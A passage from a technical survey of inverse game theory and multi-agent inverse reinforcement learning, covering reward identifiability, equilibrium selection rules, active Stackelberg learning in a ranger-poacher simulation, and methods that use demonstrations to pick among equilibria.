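The shortage grows with the number of actions. With ten actions each, one opponent policy provides nine equations for a player's 100 rewards. A Markov game adds an ambiguity over time, because an action may be attractive for its reward or for where it leads. Freihaut and Ramponi write the average reward as

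$$\sum_b y(b\mid s)\,r(s,a,b)=\tau\log x(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P^y(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $P^y$ gives the transition probabilities when the opponent follows $y$, and $V$ can be any function of the state.

They show that observing replies to two opponent policies can remove this freedom. With $S$ states, the equations for the two policies must together have rank $2S-1$, or $2S-1$ independent constraints. The player's average reward is then known up to a constant. Varying the opponent is easier than finding a second environment, which single-agent methods usually need. But the result assumes that the player's average reward is the same against both opponents even though the transitions differ. In games like the driving game, changing the opponent changes the average reward itself.

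Stronger assumptions allow a learner to recover more than averages. Freihaut and Ramponi consider separable rewards, which are the sum of a part that depends on one player's action and a part that depends on the other's. If the learner observes two environments with different transitions but the same opponent policy, the same rank condition determines the reward for the player's own actions up to a constant. Separability is a severe restriction, though, because players can then influence each other's choices only through later states. In the driving game, it would force $d_R=-d_L$, and a learner that assumed separability would recover the driver who wants to be on the left whichever side the other driver takes.

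*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* instead assumes a zero-sum game whose payoffs are weighted sums of known features, $r(a,b)=\phi(a,b)\cdot\theta$, so both players' behaviour gives information about the same $d$ weights. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, the logit formulas provide $m+n-2$ linear equations for $\theta$, and the solution is unique exactly when the equations have rank $d$. Two players with ten actions each give 18 equations, 15 more than a model with three features needs. A learner could use the extra equations to test whether the players follow the logit formula, since the equations would usually conflict if they didn't.

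Equations can outnumber the unknowns and still have too little rank to determine them. In matching pennies, one player wins an amount $\theta$ if two coins match and the other wins it if they don't. This gives two equations in one unknown, but both players flip fair coins in equilibrium whatever the value of $\theta$, so both equations reduce to $0\times\theta=0$. If a match on heads pays twice as much as any other outcome, the players no longer both flip fair coins, and the equations determine $\theta$.

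When the rank condition holds, the method estimates both policies by counting actions, then solves the equations by least squares. The typical error in the payoff table shrinks as $(m+n)/\sqrt N$ after $N$ games. When the condition fails, the method returns a set of weights that approaches the full set of feasible weights at the same rate.

Rare actions make these estimates harder, because an error in a small probability has a large effect on its logarithm. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the samples needed in a general two-player Markov game includes the factor $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the lowest probability of any action. That factor is 16 for drivers who flip coins and about 5 million for drivers in the left convention at a temperature of 0.25. The bound may be loose, but it reflects a real difficulty, since players with a firm convention rarely make the mistakes from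 which this method learns. The guarantee also concerns the gain from deviating in the game with the entropy bonus, not the Nash gap of the original game.

### Unknown temperature

All of this assumes that the learner knows how noisy the experts are. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies zero-sum games in which it doesn't. The logit formula depends only on the ratio of payoffs to temperature, so multiplying both by the same number doesn't change the experts' behaviour. Drivers who gain 1 from matching at a temperature of 0.25 behave exactly like drivers who gain 4 at a temperature of 1, so the learner can't tell from behaviour alone whether drivers are careful about a small stake or careless about a large one.

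Virk and colleagues fix the scale by assuming that the length of the weight vector $\theta$ is known, for example 1. They prove that the learner can then recover the weights and the temperature if and only if the equations have rank $d$ and the players do not all choose uniformly. Uniform play could come from zero stakes or from any amount of noise. Their method estimates the ratio $\theta/\tau$ by least squares, then rescales it to the assumed length. Its errors shrink as $1/\sqrt N$.

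The assumed length is partly a convention, and a wrong value causes limited error. If it is twice the true length, the estimated temperature and all the weights also double, but their ratios are still right. In a test with 20 actions per player and eight features, Virk and colleagues assumed lengths from a tenth of the true length to ten times it, and the relative sizes of the recovered weights stayed accurate throughout.

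The ratio is enough to predict how the same players would respond to a new opponent. It also determines whether the driving game has only one equilibrium, because the threshold is a gain from matching equal to twice the temperature. The scale of the rewards matters when a change to the game has its own units. For example, to predict the effect of a £50 fine, a learner has to know how large the recovered rewards are in pounds.

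Pooled data can look like noise. In the pooled clips where 70% of drivers keep left, a learner that knows the payoffs but looks at each driver separately could explain the drivers' choices with a temperature of about 0.47. The drivers in fact made no mistakes, and the learner could detect its error by noticing that the clips contain no mismatches.

### Opponents who adapt

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (October 2026), Bergerault and colleagues argue that the Nash gap is the wrong measure when the learner will face people who adapt. They call it "oblivious" because it ignores how other players would respond to a deviation. They accept that it remains useful when the opponents' policies are fixed, or when the learned policy is a starting point for further training towards a Nash equilibrium.

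Their alternative comes from Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. Write $y^*(x)$ for the follower's logit response to the leader's policy $x$, and $r_1(x,y)$ for the leader's expected reward. The Stackelberg sub-optimality of $x$ is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(x)=\max_{x'}r_1\big(x',y^*(x')\big)-r_1\big(x,y^*(x)\big).$$

The Nash gap and Stackelberg sub-optimality can differ sharply. In the driving game, the Nash gap is zero when both players choose a side by coin flip. But if the leader visibly commits to the left, a follower with a temperature of 0.25 matches that choice 98% of the time instead of 50%, so the coin flip's Stackelberg sub-optimality is 0.48.

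This measure is more suitable for a patrol whose routine others can observe than for two drivers who meet without warning, since neither driver can commit first. It also counts only the leader's reward. Bergerault and colleagues make a stronger case against methods that query experts by controlling one player after another, which is unrealistic when the other player is a competitor or an attacker. A leader can still vary its own policy and observe the result.

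### Learning by varying the policy

In Bergerault and colleagues' model, the learner knows its own rewards and the follower's temperature, and tries to learn the follower's rewards well enough to choose a good policy. They prove that recordings of one fixed leader policy may never be enough for this. Their proof uses two versions of a game in which the leader and the follower each have two actions, and the leader earns 1 whenever the follower takes its first action.

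Suppose the recordings come from a leader who chooses evenly between its two actions. In one version of the game, the follower increasingly prefers its first action as the leader plays its own first action more often, while in the other it increasingly prefers its second. At an even split, the follower is indifferent in both versions, so the recordings show it choosing each action with equal probability either way. With a temperature of 0.25, the right commitment would make the follower take the desired action 88% of the time, and the wrong one only 12%. Whatever policy the learner chooses, its losses in the two versions add up to 0.76, so it loses at least 0.38 in one of them.

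The game in the proof was chosen to fit the recorded policy. If the leader had played its first action 60% of the time in these same two versions, the follower would have taken its first action 60% of the time in one and 40% in the other, and a few hundred observations would have been enough to tell them apart. But the underlying problem is common. If the follower has n actions, one leader policy provides at most n − 1 equations for the unknown weights in the follower's rewards. If there are more than n − 1 weights, some combination of them has no effect on the recordings. The two explanations of the drivers who keep left differ in such a combination.

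Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm chooses leader policies that reveal these combinations. After each response, it finds the weights on the $d$ known features that best explain all the responses so far. It then estimates how informative each possible policy $x$ would be, using the Fisher information

$$I_x=\frac{1}{\tau^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{b\sim y^*(x)}\big[\psi_x(b)\big],$$

where $\psi_x(b)$ is the average feature vector of the follower's action $b$ when the leader plays $x$. A policy is informative if the follower's likely actions have very different features. The algorithm adds up the information from previous rounds in a matrix $G$ and picks the policy with the largest trace of $G^{-1}I_x$. This favours directions in which the weights are still uncertain.

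One of their test games shows why the choice matters. Only the leader's first action affects the follower's rewards. If the leader has 100 actions and plays them all equally often, a follower with a temperature of 0.5 takes its preferred action 50.5% of the time, and it would take around 40,000 rounds to distinguish that from indifference. If the leader commits to its first action, the follower takes its preferred action 88% of the time, and the preference is obvious within a few dozen rounds. In the experiment, the algorithm learned the unknown weight quickly.

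After $K$ adaptive rounds, the algorithm's leader is sub-optimal by at most order $d/\sqrt K$ with high probability. Bergerault and colleagues prove a lower bound of a constant times $\sqrt{d/K}$, using a game in which one of $d$ similar-looking leader actions makes the follower slightly more likely to do what the leader wants. They say that the algorithm's average error matches this lower bound. But averaging their high-probability bound gives $d/\sqrt K$ again, so a gap of a factor of $\sqrt d$ appears to remain between the upper and lower bounds.

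The guarantee also requires a warm-up phase before the adaptive rounds, to bring the first estimate close enough to the truth. If the follower has $B$ actions and its weight vector has length at most $W$, the warm-up grows as

$$\frac{W}{\tau}\,e^{2W/\tau}\,B\,d^2.$$

The exponential is the cost of watching a nearly rational follower, who seldom reveals how much worse its rejected actions are.

### Rangers and poachers

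Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. The simulation comes from GUARD, a benchmark of security games, and uses recorded elephant movements. It represents the park as a five-by-five grid with 23 accessible cells. Rangers commit to a probability for each of 23 ten-step patrol schedules, and a poacher then picks a cell according to the logit formula. The poacher's reward depends on the value of the animals in the cell and how much of it the patrol covers. Full coverage reduces the reward by two thirds, and the learner has to discover this.

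The researchers compared the algorithm with two simpler leaders. One picked a random policy in every round, and the other picked one at random and kept it. Three other methods learned from experts who were already playing an equilibrium. This is a considerable advantage, because someone must have solved the game first. Each method had data on up to 1,600 poacher actions, and the researchers repeated the test 50 times.

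On the rangers' original objective, the active algorithm did about as well as the best method that learned from experts. Bergerault and colleagues then gave each method ten new objectives that favoured different parts of the park, without letting it watch the poacher again. The active algorithm chose better patrols for these objectives than the expert-based methods and the two simpler leaders did. By observing responses to varied patrols, it had learned how the poacher would react to patrols that no expert had needed to use.

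The theory doesn't explain this success by itself. Even without its constants and logarithmic factors, the formula for the warm-up gives nearly 100,000 poacher actions here. The researchers used a warm-up of 50 actions or none, and found that it made little difference.

The simulated poacher was also an ideal subject because it followed the logit formula exactly, at a temperature the learner knew, and responded to each patrol policy without planning ahead. A real poacher who realised that the rangers were learning from each raid could avoid a valuable site for a while to draw the patrols elsewhere.

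## Assuming a rule that selects the equilibrium

Noise makes the equilibrium unique only in some games, and payoff bounds that assume no selection rule are often wide. A learner can instead assume a rule, for instance that experts always play the equilibrium that gives them the highest payoffs. It then has to consider only rewards under which that rule selects the demonstrated equilibrium.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

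The two best-known rules, payoff dominance and risk dominance, come from Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player earns more in it. Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that players lose more by leaving. In a game with two players and two actions each, this is the equilibrium where the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger.

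Payoff dominance and risk dominance select different equilibria in the stag hunt. Each hunter gets 4 at both-stag and 3 at both-hare, so both-stag is payoff-dominant. A hunter who leaves both-stag loses 4 − 3 = 1, and one who leaves both-hare loses 3 − 0 = 3. The products of the two hunters' losses are 1 for both-stag and 9 for both-hare, so both-hare is risk-dominant. Hare is also the better choice for a hunter who has no idea what the partner will do and treats stag and hare as equally likely, since the expected payoff is 3 from hunting hare and 2 from hunting stag.

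Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, illustrate the appeal of risk dominance with a bet. A player who accepts the bet wins $10,000 if another person also accepts it, and loses $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but they believe many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the other person first. Harsanyi and Selten nonetheless ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance. Harsanyi later proposed a different rule in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995). This rule uses the strength of the players' incentives to estimate how likely each equilibrium is, and selects the most likely one.

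Suppose a learner knows that a hunter gets 3 for hunting hare and nothing for hunting stag alone, but doesn't know the payoff $v$ that each hunter gets from a shared stag. Both-stag is risk-dominant when $v$ is more than 6, so the learner's conclusions about $v$ depend on the rule it assumes.

| Observed play | Equilibrium only | Payoff dominance | Risk dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | $v\ge3$ | $v\ge3$ | $v\ge6$ |
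| Both hunt hare | Any $v$ | $v\le3$ | $v\le6$ |

The true value is 4. Assuming risk dominance gives the wrong answer if the hunters chose stag, and assuming payoff dominance gives the wrong answer if they chose hare. Either way, the inferred game fits the recordings perfectly, and the error shows up when conditions change. Suppose a new tax takes 2 from each hunter's share of a stag. A learner that inferred $v\ge6$ would think a share was still worth at least 4 and would keep hunting stag with a loyal partner. But the share would be worth only 2, so the learner would do better to hunt hare.

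Risk dominance has several versions when there are more than two players. Van Damme and Carlsson compare rules that agree for two hunters but not for larger groups. Suppose ten hunters must all take part to catch a stag, and let $x$ be the value of a hare as a fraction of one share of the stag. The rule that compares products of deviation losses selects hare when $x$ is above 1/2, however many hunters there are. Harsanyi and Selten's definition starts from the expectation that each hunter goes for the stag with probability $1-x$, so the other nine all do so with probability $(1-x)^9$. It selects hare when $x$ exceeds that probability, which is when $x$ is above about 0.18. If a hare is worth 0.3 of a share, the first rule selects stag and the second selects hare.

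### Five assumptions about two players

*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) presents a separate method for each of five assumptions about how two experts play. In the paper, "utilitarian" means that the experts maximise the sum of their values.

| Assumption | What must be true of the experts' play |
|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | No joint action has a higher total value |
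| Adversarial equilibrium | It is a Nash equilibrium, and neither player would be hurt if the other changed action |
| Coordination equilibrium | It is a Nash equilibrium, and no joint action would give either player more |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | It has the highest total value of any correlated equilibrium |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | It has the highest total value of any Nash equilibrium |

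In a Markov game, these conditions apply in every state, with long-run values in place of immediate payoffs. The learner knows the experts' policies and the transitions, so the values are linear in the unknown rewards and the first three assumptions become linear inequalities. Among the rewards that satisfy them, the method picks those closest to a prior guess.

The two utilitarian equilibria are harder, because the learner would have to compare the experts' play with every other equilibrium of a game it doesn't know. Lin and colleagues require only that the observed play be an equilibrium, and put the rest of the assumption into the objective:

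$$\max_{r_1,r_2}\ \sum_s\Big[V(s)-\lambda\big(y(s)-V(s)\big)\Big]-\text{penalty}.$$

Here $V(s)$ is the experts' total value from state $s$, and $y(s)$ is the highest total they could reach by choosing any joint action once and then returning to their usual policies. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method favours rewards that leave little to gain from such a change. The penalty can discourage non-zero rewards or express other prior knowledge. The method favours rewards that fit the assumption, but it doesn't guarantee that the experts' equilibrium has the highest total.

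The extra constraints do not always remove the ambiguity in the rewards. If two experts hunt stag, the coordination assumption rules out games in which both would get a higher payoff by hunting hare. But it allows both of Freihaut and Ramponi's false stag hunts, because hunting stag together gives each player the highest payoff in those games too. If the experts hunt hare, the coordination assumption excludes the true game, because both would get a higher payoff there by hunting stag. The adversarial assumption fits the true game even though the hunters have no conflict, because a hare hunter still gets 3 if the other switches to stag.

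Lin and colleagues say that each of their solutions is unique if it exists. The driving game is a counterexample for all but the adversarial equilibrium. Both-left and both-right have the same total value, and each gives both drivers their highest possible payoff, so assuming any of the other four solutions still leaves two conventions. The game's only adversarial equilibrium is the pair of coin flips, because a driver who flips a coin earns 1/2 on average whatever the other driver does. Other games can have several adversarial equilibria, but the chain of inequalities for zero-sum games also holds for these equilibria, so they all have the same value and players can safely choose their strategies from different ones.

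Lin and colleagues tested four of the methods on two small grid games in which two players try to get home. The players had separate homes in the first game and a shared one in the second, which also had barriers that blocked a move half the time. The table gives the error in the recovered rewards after rescaling, with the first game's result listed first.

| Experts' actual play | Matching method | Single-agent method | Decentralised method |
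|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.0015, 0.0002 | 0.061, 0.060 | 0.104, 0.106 |
| Coordination | 0.026, 0.026 | 0.409, 0.319 | 0.085, 0.083 |
| Utilitarian correlated | 0.0013, below 0.0001 | 0.287, 0.311 | 0.089, 0.083 |
| Utilitarian Nash | 0, 0 | 0.271, 0.283 | 0.104, 0.103 |

The single-agent method treats the other player as part of the environment. The decentralised method recovers each player's rewards separately, assuming a Nash equilibrium. In the last row, the decentralised method uses the same equilibrium constraints as the matching method, so the difference between 0.10 and 0 must come from the objective and the prior knowledge built into it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the results benefited from strong prior information and from experts who played exactly the assumed equilibrium. They didn't test what happens when the method assumes the wrong equilibrium.

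Their test of the adversarial method shows how much the prior can matter. The experts played a simplified, zero-sum football game, and a new player then trained on the recovered rewards. With the least informative prior, this player won none of 5,000 rounds against an opponent that knew the true rewards, and lost 32%. With the most informative prior, it won 25% and lost 25%.

A selection rule doesn't supply the experts' replies in states that the demonstrations leave out, and these gaps also caused errors. In the first grid game, which has 72 states, Lin and colleagues replaced the experts' policy with random play in some states. The error for the utilitarian Nash method rose from 0 to 0.052 with one such state and to 0.116 with ten.

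### The least committed correlated equilibrium

*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) avoids choosing among Nash equilibria by predicting a distribution over joint actions instead of a separate policy for each player. It studies normal-form games in which each player's payoff is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel use, with unknown weights $w$.

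The method considers switches, in which a player who would have taken one action takes another instead. For a switch $f$ and a distribution $\sigma$, let $R_f(\sigma)$ be the average change that the switch makes to the player's features. The player's expected gain, or regret, is then $w\cdot R_f(\sigma)$. Write $\tilde\sigma$ for the demonstrated frequencies and $\hat\sigma$ for the prediction. The learner solves

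$$\max_{\hat\sigma,\,\eta}\ -\sum_a\hat\sigma(a)\log\hat\sigma(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_f(\hat\sigma)=\sum_g\eta_{f,g}\,R_g(\tilde\sigma)\ \text{ for every switch } f,$$

where $\hat\sigma$ and each $\eta_f$ are probability distributions. The constraint makes the regret for every switch a weighted average of regrets in the demonstrations. Whatever the true weights are, the largest regret under the prediction can't exceed the largest in the demonstrations. If the experts play an exact correlated equilibrium, so does the prediction. Maximising entropy then picks the distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond these constraints.

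This problem is convex because regret is linear in the probabilities of joint actions, so the average of two distributions that meet the constraints also meets them. Averaging two Nash equilibria may not give another Nash equilibrium. For example, averaging both-left and both-right gives a shared coin flip, which two drivers choosing independently can't produce. Entropy is strictly concave, so exactly one distribution that meets the constraints maximises it, and a standard solver can find that distribution without first choosing an equilibrium.

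A unique prediction may still differ from the convention in the demonstrations. Suppose the drivers always keep left, and the only feature is whether they choose the same side. In the demonstrations, switching from left to right reduces this feature by 1, while switching from right to left changes nothing because nobody drives on the right. The constraints then allow any prediction whose regrets lie between −1 and 0. The one with the highest entropy gives all four combinations of sides equal probability, so it predicts a crash half the time.

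Extra constraints can prevent this. In an extended version of the paper, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) suggest also matching the players' payoff features, or requiring the regret for each switch to equal its observed value.

| Constraints | Predicted play |
|---|---|
| Weighted averages of observed regrets | Each of the four combinations, 25% |
| Also match payoff features | Both left 50%, both right 50% |
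| Match each switch's own regret | Both left 100% |

The choice of features can have the same effect. If matching on the left and matching on the right are separate features, even the original constraints force both drivers to keep left. The learner must then allow for drivers who care which side they are on, and anything other than the demonstrated convention would give some of them more regret.

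Players usually need a common signal, such as a traffic light, to carry out the prediction. Waugh and colleagues prove an exception for two-player games in which the payoffs always add up to the same amount. If the demonstrations are a Nash equilibrium of such a game, a version of the method gives policies that are also a Nash equilibrium and that the players can follow independently.

The approach can also help on real data. Waugh and colleagues used 2,205 observations from 40 Texas counties to predict when six hotel chains would open or close hotels. A version that matched both regrets and payoffs improved on a simple frequency model by 6.3%, compared with 2.6% for logistic regression and 4.3% for a single-agent method. The improvement came from predicting which chain would act, since the three methods were about equally good at predicting whether any chain would.

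### From equilibrium constraints to a classifier

Multi-agent GAIL, Song and colleagues' 2018 adversarial method, starts from the constraints that define a Nash equilibrium: in every state, no action may be worth more to a player than following their policy. The derivation extends each constraint from one action to a sequence of $t$ actions by the same player, and attaches a penalty weight to each sequence. If the weights equal the probabilities of the sequences when player $i$ follows $\pi_i$ and the others follow the experts, the total penalty approaches

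$$\sum_i\Big[V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^E)-V_i(\pi^E)\Big]$$

as $t$ grows. This is the sum of what each player would gain by deviating alone from the experts' equilibrium. The inverse problem is to find rewards that make these gains as small as possible, subject to a cost on the rewards. With a suitable cost, choosing rewards becomes training a classifier for each player, and the working algorithm solves

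$$\min_\pi\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_i\log D_i(s,a_i)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_i\log\big(1-D_i(s,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

$D_i$ estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learned policy rather than the expert, and each policy learns to lower this estimate.

Theorem 6, which connects the inverse problem to imitation, assumes that the game has a unique solution under every reward function the inverse step might return. Song and colleagues define the solution as the Nash equilibrium with the highest entropy. Even when the solution is unique, it can be the wrong equilibrium. In the true driving game, the equilibrium with the highest entropy is for each driver to choose a side by flipping a coin, even if the experts always keep left.

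The working algorithm imitates the demonstrated states and actions without computing that equilibrium, so experts who keep left produce learners who keep left. Song and colleagues also state that exact matching recovers the experts' policies, but this may not hold in states the experts never reach, as Tang and colleagues' fork shows. Pooled data create a further problem because each classifier receives only one player's action. If half the clips in the one-step driving game came from each country, neither classifier could distinguish the experts from learners who chose sides by independent coin flips. A centralised version for players with shared rewards uses one classifier that receives both actions, so it could detect when the players choose different sides.

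The adversarial methods consistently outperformed cloning on two cooperative tasks, one of which required a speaker to direct a listener to the right landmark. The centralised version matched the experts with 200 demonstrations, while cloning performed far worse than they did even with 400.

In competitive tasks, Song and colleagues tested each learned player against a cloned opponent. In a chase with three pursuers, a cloned runner scored −93.20 against cloned pursuers. A runner trained with one classifier per player scored −85.00, and one trained with a version for zero-sum games scored −89.4. In a game where one player tries to reach a landmark and the other tries to keep it away, these two methods raised the first player's score from 24.22 to 28.73 and 27.80, respectively. The tests didn't measure how much a best-responding opponent could gain against the learned players.

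Later work has replaced different parts of this method. In 2019, Lantao Yu, Song and Ermon kept the adversarial training but changed the model of the experts. MAIL-WARM (2025) and its 2026 extension to larger games use no classifier and query the experts to reduce the Nash gap directly. In robotics, diffusion policies such as MIMIC-D's now handle demonstrations that contain several ways of coordinating.

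### Checking a rule in altered games

If several rules fit the demonstrations equally well, as in the two-firm entry game, the fit isn't evidence for any one of them. The rules can still make different predictions when the game changes. Waugh and colleagues tested such predictions with seven simulated drivers choosing among four routes. Their method learned from one road network, then predicted the drivers' choices in four altered versions. The table gives the prediction error, where lower is better.

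| Change | Logistic regression | Maximum-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| Extra driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks | 3.345 | 2.965 |

Guessing uniformly gave an error of about 6.8, and knowing the drivers' true behaviour gave about 2.7. The experts in this test played a correlated equilibrium chosen for its high total payoff, which was not the selection rule the learner assumed. The method still predicted well, so an incorrect assumption about selection need not ruin predictions. In the original network, it got close to its best performance with 16 observations, although simple frequency counts performed better after about 10,000.

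Song and colleagues also tested learners in a changed environment. The experts had carried a heavy plank over flat ground, and the learners had to carry a lighter one over bumps. With ten demonstrations, cloned learners failed 39.8% of the time and adversarially trained ones 26.2%. But the adversarially trained learners could practise on the new ground, so their advantage may not come from better assumptions about the experts.

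Some payoff changes don't reveal which selection rule players use. Suppose stag hunters switch to hare when the price of a hare rises to 2. A learner that assumes payoff dominance infers that a share of stag is worth 2, while one that assumes risk dominance infers that it is worth 4. Both assumptions fit every observed hunt. Now suppose somebody starts paying lone stag hunters 1. Payoff dominance still predicts a switch at 2, because it ignores payoffs when the hunters fail to coordinate. Risk dominance predicts a switch at (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Observing the hunters at a hare price of 2.25 would show which prediction is right.

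People may not follow either rule. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combines data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one. People hunted stag more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for efficient play. In another experiment, in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?*, only half the subjects chose the action that both rules favoured.

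In the driving game, both-left and both-right have the same payoffs and the same losses from deviating, so neither rule can select between them, and nor can any other rule based only on payoffs. A learner that knows the payoffs exactly still has to watch the drivers to find out which side they use.

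## Using demonstrations to choose an equilibrium of a known game

In the driving game, a learner that already knows the payoffs may need only one clip to find out which side of the road people drive on. In larger games too, the rewards determine which policies are equilibria, and a few demonstrations may be enough to pick one.

### The equilibrium that best explains the data

Lerer and Peysakhovich describe an ideal method: of all the game's equilibria, choose the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of states and actions, the learner solves

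$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i\sum_{(s,a_i)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\ \text{being a Nash equilibrium}.$$

The driving game has only three candidate policies if the learned policy must be an equilibrium, a requirement that behavioural cloning lacks. A clip of one driver keeping left has probability 1 under the left convention, 0 under the right convention and 1/2 under coin flips. Five such clips have probability 1/32 under coin flips. Real drivers make mistakes, and a single slip would rule out the left convention, so the candidates should allow for occasional errors.

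The constraint can also fill in replies missing from the recordings, such as the incumbent's threat in the original entry game. But Lerer and Peysakhovich require a best response from every state, which rules out every equilibrium where the entrant stays out.

How much data the method needs depends on how many equilibria there are and how many each observation rules out. In one of Lerer and Peysakhovich's games, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener. A language assigns a different symbol to each landmark, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages. Learning the symbol for one landmark leaves 342 of them, a second leaves 18, and the third leaves one. If the goal is chosen at random each time, the learner hears all three symbols after 5.5 observations on average.

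The difficulty is computing the equilibria to choose from. A town with 20 junctions, each of which can follow either of two conventions, has more than a million pure equilibria, and finding even one equilibrium of a general game can be intractable. Practical methods therefore either compare a limited sample of equilibria or use the demonstrations to guide training towards the one the demonstrators play.

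### Tracking a belief during play

Robots can sample equilibria and compare them with people's current behaviour. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, study a robot that crosses an open space while people head for their own goals. The robot knows everyone's goals and cost functions, which penalise effort, speed and near-collisions, but it doesn't know who will give way to whom.

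It looks for local equilibria, in which no player gains from a small change of strategy. Two players have two such equilibria, one for each player going first. With three players, Peters and colleagues found eight: two in which everyone circles in the same direction, and one for each of the six orders in which the players can cross. If every order remains an equilibrium with five players, there are at least 120, one for each order.

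The robot first draws random starting strategies for all the players and runs a solver from each. Every run that converges gives a candidate equilibrium, which predicts where the players will be at the next step. When the robot observes their actual positions and velocities $x$, it updates the weight of candidate $k$, which predicted $\hat x_k$:

$$w_k\ \leftarrow\ w_k\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-\hat x_k\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

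The robot then solves each candidate again from the new positions, merges any that have become the same, and plays its part in the one with the highest weight. It doesn't average the candidates, because the average could send it straight at the other person. In the experiments $\sigma^2$ was 0.1. If one candidate predicts the players' movements exactly and another is off by 0.5, each observation multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 3.5. Three such observations raise the first candidate's probability from 50% to 98%.

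In 100 simulated crossings with three players, this robot and the people around it had lower costs than with a robot that picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it. Its predictions improved most in the middle of the ten-second horizon, when the players settle who goes first. Updating one candidate took just under 2 milliseconds, fast enough to update 50 in real time. With five players and 150 candidates, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, which is too slow for a moving robot.

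The simulated people all followed an equilibrium of the game that the robot was solving, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when people's costs differ from the robot's model. The robot also can't infer an equilibrium unless one of its random starts reaches it. *MultiNash-PF* (2024) aims to find several local equilibria efficiently, whereas earlier work relied on many random starts.

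Acting on the most likely equilibrium ignores the value of waiting for more evidence. Suppose a driver believes with probability 0.6 that an oncoming car will keep left, and the payoff is 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. Committing to the left has an expected payoff of 0.6. If slowing down reduces the payoff by 0.1 but reveals the other car's side, waiting has an expected payoff of 0.9. *Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games* (2022) formulates this kind of choice as a planning problem in which the equilibrium is a hidden variable and the other agents' actions are evidence about it. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023) applies a similar idea to uncertainty about what a person wants, and computes a plan for each possibility.

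That second kind of uncertainty is common. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) points out that a real-world robot typically knows only its own objective. The robot then has to infer both the other players' rewards and their equilibrium, which brings back the ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning.

### Adding demonstrations to self-play

In self-play, a learner trains all the players together in a simulator. If training converges to an equilibrium, which one it reaches can depend on chance. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, observationally augmented self-play, adds a reward for agreeing with the demonstrations. Each player maximises

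$$V_i(\pi)+\lambda\sum_{(s,a_i)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on imitation. (The paper's printed formula gives the two terms opposite signs, but its description makes the intention clear.)

A small calculation shows how the extra term works. Suppose the learner has one clip of each driver keeping left. A driver whose partner keeps left with probability $q$ chooses a probability $p$ to maximise

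$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)+\lambda\log p.$$

Both drivers keeping left is always an equilibrium of this modified game. In any other equilibrium, both drivers use the same $p$, which satisfies $2p^2-p+\lambda=0$. This equation has no solution when $\lambda$ is above 1/8, so the keep-right convention disappears and self-play can only settle on keeping left.

A smaller weight on the extra term distorts the wrong convention but does not remove it. At $\lambda=0.1$, the modified game has another equilibrium in which each driver keeps left 14% of the time. In 24% of encounters, one driver keeps left and the other keeps right. In the true game, either driver could gain 0.1 by always keeping right.

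Lerer and Peysakhovich give a starker example of a new equilibrium. Five agents each choose A or B, and each earns 1 for every other agent who makes the same choice. The true game's pure equilibria are all-A and all-B. If imitation forces one agent to choose A, the other four can settle on B, since each of them earns 3 and would earn only 1 by switching. The forced agent earns nothing and could gain 4 by joining them. To rule out such outcomes, the learner can reduce $\lambda$ to zero during training. In their experiments, they kept $\lambda$ at 1 and found that the learned policies still fitted the existing conventions.

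### When demonstrations can only help

Another way to avoid new equilibria is to let the data affect only where training starts. Lerer and Peysakhovich analyse this for two-player games with pure equilibria. Their learner begins with a random policy and overwrites it with the experts' action in every state that appears in the data. In training, the players then take turns switching to a best response. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which this process reaches it.

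Their theorem needs a condition called Markov strategic complements. Given an equilibrium $A$ and two policies for one player, the first policy is closer to $A$ if, in every state, it takes either the same action as the second or the action from $A$. The game meets the condition if moving one player closer to an equilibrium always moves the other player's best response closer to it. If the game meets this condition and best responses always converge, demonstrations from $A$ never shrink its basin of attraction, and at least one state's demonstration enlarges it.

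The first part of the proof compares training with and without the data. The overwritten policy starts closer to $A$ and, by the condition, stays closer after every round of best responses. So if training without the data reaches $A$, training with the data does too. The second part starts with a policy outside the basin and changes it to match $A$ one state at a time. The policy must enter the basin at some step, so a demonstration of the state changed at that step would bring the previous policy into the basin.

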